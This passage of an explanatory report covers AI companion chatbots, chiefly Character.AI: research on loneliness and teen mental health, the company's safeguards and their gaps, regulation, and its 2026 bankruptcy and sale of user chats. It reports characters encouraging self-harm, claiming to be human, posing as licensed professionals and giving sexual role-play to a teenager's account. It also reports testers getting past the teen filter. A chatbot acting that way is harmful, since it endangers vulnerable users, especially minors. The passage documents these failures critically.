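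The random assignment produced small differences. People who used either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. People assigned personal conversations ended it slightly lonelier, but less dependent, than those who could choose any topic. Even these results need some care, because they are adjusted for the time people spent chatting, and the voices led people to chat for longer.

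Critics quote a different finding, that participants who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less with other people, even allowing for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so loneliness could have led to longer conversations just as easily as the reverse. Every group used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Average use was also only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, which is very unlike months of role-play with one character.

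*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, all adults, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being at the end. But people who were using chatbots heavily at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. This fits the theory that chatbots displace human company, but all three were measured in the same follow-up survey, so unhappiness or isolation might equally have come first. The indirect associations between chatbot use and well-being were also tiny, at 0.02 or 0.03 standard deviations, and 63% of the original sample had dropped out.

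*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) uses public Reddit posts, so it does not depend on people remembering how they felt. According to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, the researchers compared the language of nearly 2,000 Replika users in the year before and the year after they first mentioned the app. Afterwards, their posts showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. This is more worrying than a single survey because the researchers matched similar users and followed them over time. But matching on earlier posts cannot account for a later event, such as a break-up, that may both cause distress and lead someone to download a companion.

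### Studies of teenagers

Most of this research concerns adults. Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, reviewed the studies of adolescents and found mainly surveys taken at a single point in time. In the largest survey on chatbot harms they describe, Hinduja and Patchin questioned 3,466 young Americans. In that survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger adolescents reported both more often than older ones.

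Those figures are alarming but deserve the same caution as the case of the thirty Replika users, because they rest on what respondents reported. The dispute over Setzer's last messages shows how differently people can read the same words. Still, if even a small part of the reports is accurate, chatbots give harmful replies to ordinary users as well as to testers who look for them.

Only one study in the review followed adolescents over time to see whether poor mental health or dependence on AI came first. Among Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. A wish for escape and social connection partly explained the link. This is the best evidence that troubled teenagers turn to chatbots, and it counts against the simplest account of harm, in which dependence worsens mental health. But the study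 covers AI in general rather than companion chatbots, and an average across many adolescents can hide a few whose mental health AI made much worse. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not point to chatbots as a direct cause of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, though they still recommend monitoring and safeguards for adolescents at risk.

Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people to see how chatbot use affects their risk of suicide. They propose recruiting adolescents already at high risk, for example from a psychiatric ward, and asking them several times a day about their mood, their suicidal thoughts and whom they have turned to for support. If participants agreed, researchers could match these answers to transcripts of their chatbot conversations to see whether distress tends to rise before or after a long conversation. Such a study would probably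 reveal little about deaths. At the rate assumed earlier, about one in 10,000 ordinary teenagers would die by suicide in two years, so even a large study would have to rely on suicidal thoughts and attempts, which are far more common than deaths and usually do not lead to one.

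## What Character.AI changed and whether it worked

In 2024, Character.AI added warnings and filters to make conversations with characters safer for teenagers. A year later, it gave up on that approach and barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

### Warnings, filters and a model for teenagers

Shortly before Garcia sued, the company introduced the crisis-line pop-up, which appeared when a user typed certain phrases about suicide or self-harm. This addressed part of her complaint, because the pop-up came from the app itself and the character did not have to break role. But phrase detection works only if the user writes plainly. It might have caught the messages in which Setzer told Dany that he was thinking about suicide, but would probably have missed his last ones, about coming home.

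Futurism tested the pop-up by talking to characters about suicide and found that it rarely appeared. The test, though informal, is fairly strong evidence of a fault, since the pop-up should have appeared whenever a user wrote about suicide. It doesn't show how many users in real distress were not given the hotline number, or how many of those who saw it would have called.

The company announced its other early changes in October 2024, as the lawsuit became public. A notice would tell users when they had spent an hour on the app, a revised disclaimer would remind them that the character was not a real person, and stricter limits would make minors less likely to see sexual or other sensitive replies. The notice interrupted a long session without ending it. The disclaimer could help a user who didn't realize he was talking to a chatbot, but Setzer reportedly knew. Some characters also contradicted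 the disclaimer, still claiming to be real when Common Sense Media tested them the following year.

In December 2024, the same week the two Texas parents sued, the company said it had built a separate model for teenagers. Users who had registered as under 18 would get more cautious replies, particularly on romantic subjects, and additional filters would check both their messages and the model's replies. This went further than a warning because it changed the conversation itself. But the app determined age only from the date of birth entered at registration, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 20 got the adult model. The teenage model also didn't reliably protect users who gave their real age. Common Sense Media's testers obtained sexual role-play on an account registered to a 14-year-old.

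In March 2025, Character.AI introduced the parental controls it had promised the previous December, in the form of a weekly email to parents. The email listed how long the teenager had spent on the app and with which characters, but didn't include their conversations. Garcia might have learned from such an email that her son's "little game" was taking up hours of his day. However, the teenager had to enter the parent's address, so the emails were least likely to reach the parents of a child who was hiding his use of the app.

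### Pressure from regulators and legislators

Several states began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office in *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they tested their chatbots for harm to children, how they limited children's use and how they made money from engagement. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, so the orders were not a finding against Character.AI.

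California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, the next month. It requires operators to tell users they are talking to a machine wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and to maintain and publish a procedure for responding to suicidal messages. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or urging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages. A similar but narrower law took effect in New York in November 2025.

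SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026. Its rule on breaks is less strict than the one-hour interval Character.AI promised in 2024, and it does not ban open-ended chat with minors. On 28 October 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill that would ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day.

### The end of open-ended chat for minors

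Character.AI first limited under-18s to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then reduced the limit, and ended the chats by 25 November 2025. It said it was responding to news reports and to regulators' questions about the content teenagers might see and how open-ended chat might affect them even when the filters worked perfectly. The second concern is close to Garcia's theory of the case. The company did not admit that its app had hurt anyone. It also faced lawsuits, investigations and a possible federal ban, and outsiders cannot tell which of these most influenced its decision.

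Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors depends on identifying which users are minors. The company introduced age assurance, in which its own software estimated from a user's activity whether they were an adult. Users judged to be minors could prove otherwise through an outside verification service. Such software can mistake minors for adults or adults for minors, and reducing one error usually increases the other. The California Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that there were more than 21 million US accounts, with over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. If, for illustration, the software mistook one in ten of those minors for adults and one in twenty adults for minors, about 210,000 minors would keep their open-ended chats, and about 945,000 adults would have to prove their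 age or lose theirs. A company that is short of money has an obvious reason to prefer mistaking minors for adults.

Teenagers could still use the app, but the company replaced chat with Stories, a form of interactive fiction in which users pick characters and a premise, then steer the plot by choosing between options. This format gives teenagers fewer chances to confide in a character or be told that the character loves them. But a language model still generates the text, so it can produce harmful content even if the format discourages attachment.

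Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in January 2026, the first such suit by a state. He alleged that its age checks were weak and that it had left Stories open to minors. The public could read only part of the complaint until an unredacted version appeared in October. No court has tested the allegations, but they are more informative than a journalist's trial of the app because the state draws on the company's own records. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) describes a notice that other states later filed, which relies on Kentucky's complaint for the number of US accounts in those records, 21.6 million. The two main allegations differ in weight. Weak age checks would undermine the ban itself. The company left Stories open on purpose, so the dispute there is over whether the replacement was safe enough.

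In October 2026 the technology site Android Authority tried to reproduce the behaviour alleged against the app and failed. This is mildly encouraging about the app at that time, but it does not contradict Kentucky or the families, whose allegations concern earlier conversations, often on earlier versions. A small test can also miss frequent failures. If a tester holds 20 conversations and none goes wrong, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a failure. On an app with millions of users, even that rate would mean a great many bad conversations.

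Futurism found a safeguard missing in 2024, and Android Authority found no misbehaviour in its test two years later, after the company had changed its models, filters and rules, so the two results don't contradict each other. The app may well have improved. Neither test can show whether the changes reduced harm to teenagers. To find that out, researchers would need to know what happened to the users, including those who moved to another chatbot when Character.AI turned them away.

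### The objection that adults were left out

Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers and the director of the Tech Justice Law Project, objected that the age limit did not change the design features that make users emotionally dependent, and that adults can become dependent too. She also worried about teenagers who would suddenly lose a character they relied on. The distress that Replika users reported after their bot changed suggests that this worry is plausible. The company reduced the time limit in steps, which gave teenagers some warning, but only a few weeks.

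In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company defending its policy changes as "extraordinary steps" and, in many respects, "more conservative than our peers". In 2026 the company said it would also direct users who expressed thoughts of self-harm to support, monitor conversations more closely and let users block one another. These precautions are useful, but they do not resolve the problem Jain raises, because a character can comply with all of them and still be designed to keep a lonely person talking.

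The company could better reply that adults are entitled to choose entertainment that is not good for them, and that the experiments on adults have found small average effects, some of them favourable. Jain's argument is strongest for adults who fare worse than the average and for those who have just turned 18. The company bars users from open-ended chat until that birthday, then lets them chat as much as they like with the same characters.

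### The bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company said it had not brought in enough cash because of its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

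The filing does not show how much each cause contributed. In *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, Koebler (2026) emphasises costs and notes that the company was still using up its cash quickly after making its product worse for users. His headline generalises a good deal from one company with unusual legal troubles. Still, the ban for teenagers was probably not the main cause of the bankruptcy, because registered minors held only about a tenth of the company's US accounts. They may have used the app more than adults did, but their return alone would not offset losses of around $100 million a year.

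Disney made the first offer, in an agreement with the company dated the day after the filing. The agreement made Disney the "stalking horse", a bidder whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. For $20 million, Disney would get a permanent but non-exclusive licence to some of the company's technology and other intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, but not the app or its users' conversations. *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company's notice of the sale, also mentions a services agreement between the two companies from 18 September, so Disney had been preparing for some weeks before the bankruptcy.

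### The fight over the conversations

Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general told the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address child safety, age checks and privacy. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), they alleged that characters had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexual and violent material, and encouraged children to take drugs, commit crimes and hide things from their parents.

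The states set nine conditions for any buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the draft contract for the sale of the app, which the company published in early November, contained none of them. Under the draft, investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a problem serious enough to change the deal. By then, Judge Brendan Shannon had indicated that he would overrule the states' objections to the auction rules, so the conditions were most likely to be included in the order approving the sale, if anywhere.

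On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm that had existed for one day, as opening bidder for the app. Hong (2026) reports in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the firm offered $10 million in cash and would take on some of the company's liabilities. The company asked the court to keep the name of the firm's backer confidential, but the judge approved the bid on condition that the backer came forward. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

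*AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) reports that by this time 42 attorneys general were objecting to the sale and had filed a separate objection to the Disney licence. In some of the chats for sale, users had told "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Every chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and users the company had flagged also had risk scores. *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (Illinois Attorney General's Office, 2026) gives the fullest account of the objections. The proposed terms allowed the buyer to ignore the company's privacy promises, refuse deletion requests and resell the data. The states wanted the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale and to impose conditions protecting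 the remaining users.

The states had a good legal argument. The privacy policy included the promise that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". If a sale of personal data would break such a promise, a US bankruptcy court can approve it only after a privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and only if nobody has shown that the sale would violate another law. The states argued that it would violate several, including the federal rule against sharing the data of children under 13 without a parent's consent. According to Hong, they also argued in their filing that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state companion-chatbot laws require. If the states had won only on privacy, a buyer could have taken over the app without its old conversations and started new ones under looser rules.

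At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs won the app, the brand and the company's AI models with a bid worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won its licence for $20 million. Together, the bids equal about a twentieth of investors' 2023 valuation of the company. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the data is moving with the app so that users can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that the new owner is committed to its safety and privacy standards.

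The company also says that no accounts of under-18 users, or their data, will go to Smirks and Pangs. That gives the states much, but not all, of what they had asked for. If a teenager registered as an adult and the age checks missed him, his conversations would presumably be transferred with the adults'. The states also want to protect chats that users wrote as minors, and someone who confided in a character at 16 in 2023 is an adult now. The company does not say in its statement what will happen to such chats.

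To keep its commitment to safety, the new owner will also need people to maintain the filters and age checks. Disney has said it will hire most of the company's staff, Dupré reports, while the contract the states examined in November required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. The buyer will have to find other people or keep some of the staff Disney does not take. Judge Shannon has scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026. If he approves them, the company expects to complete them around 31 December.
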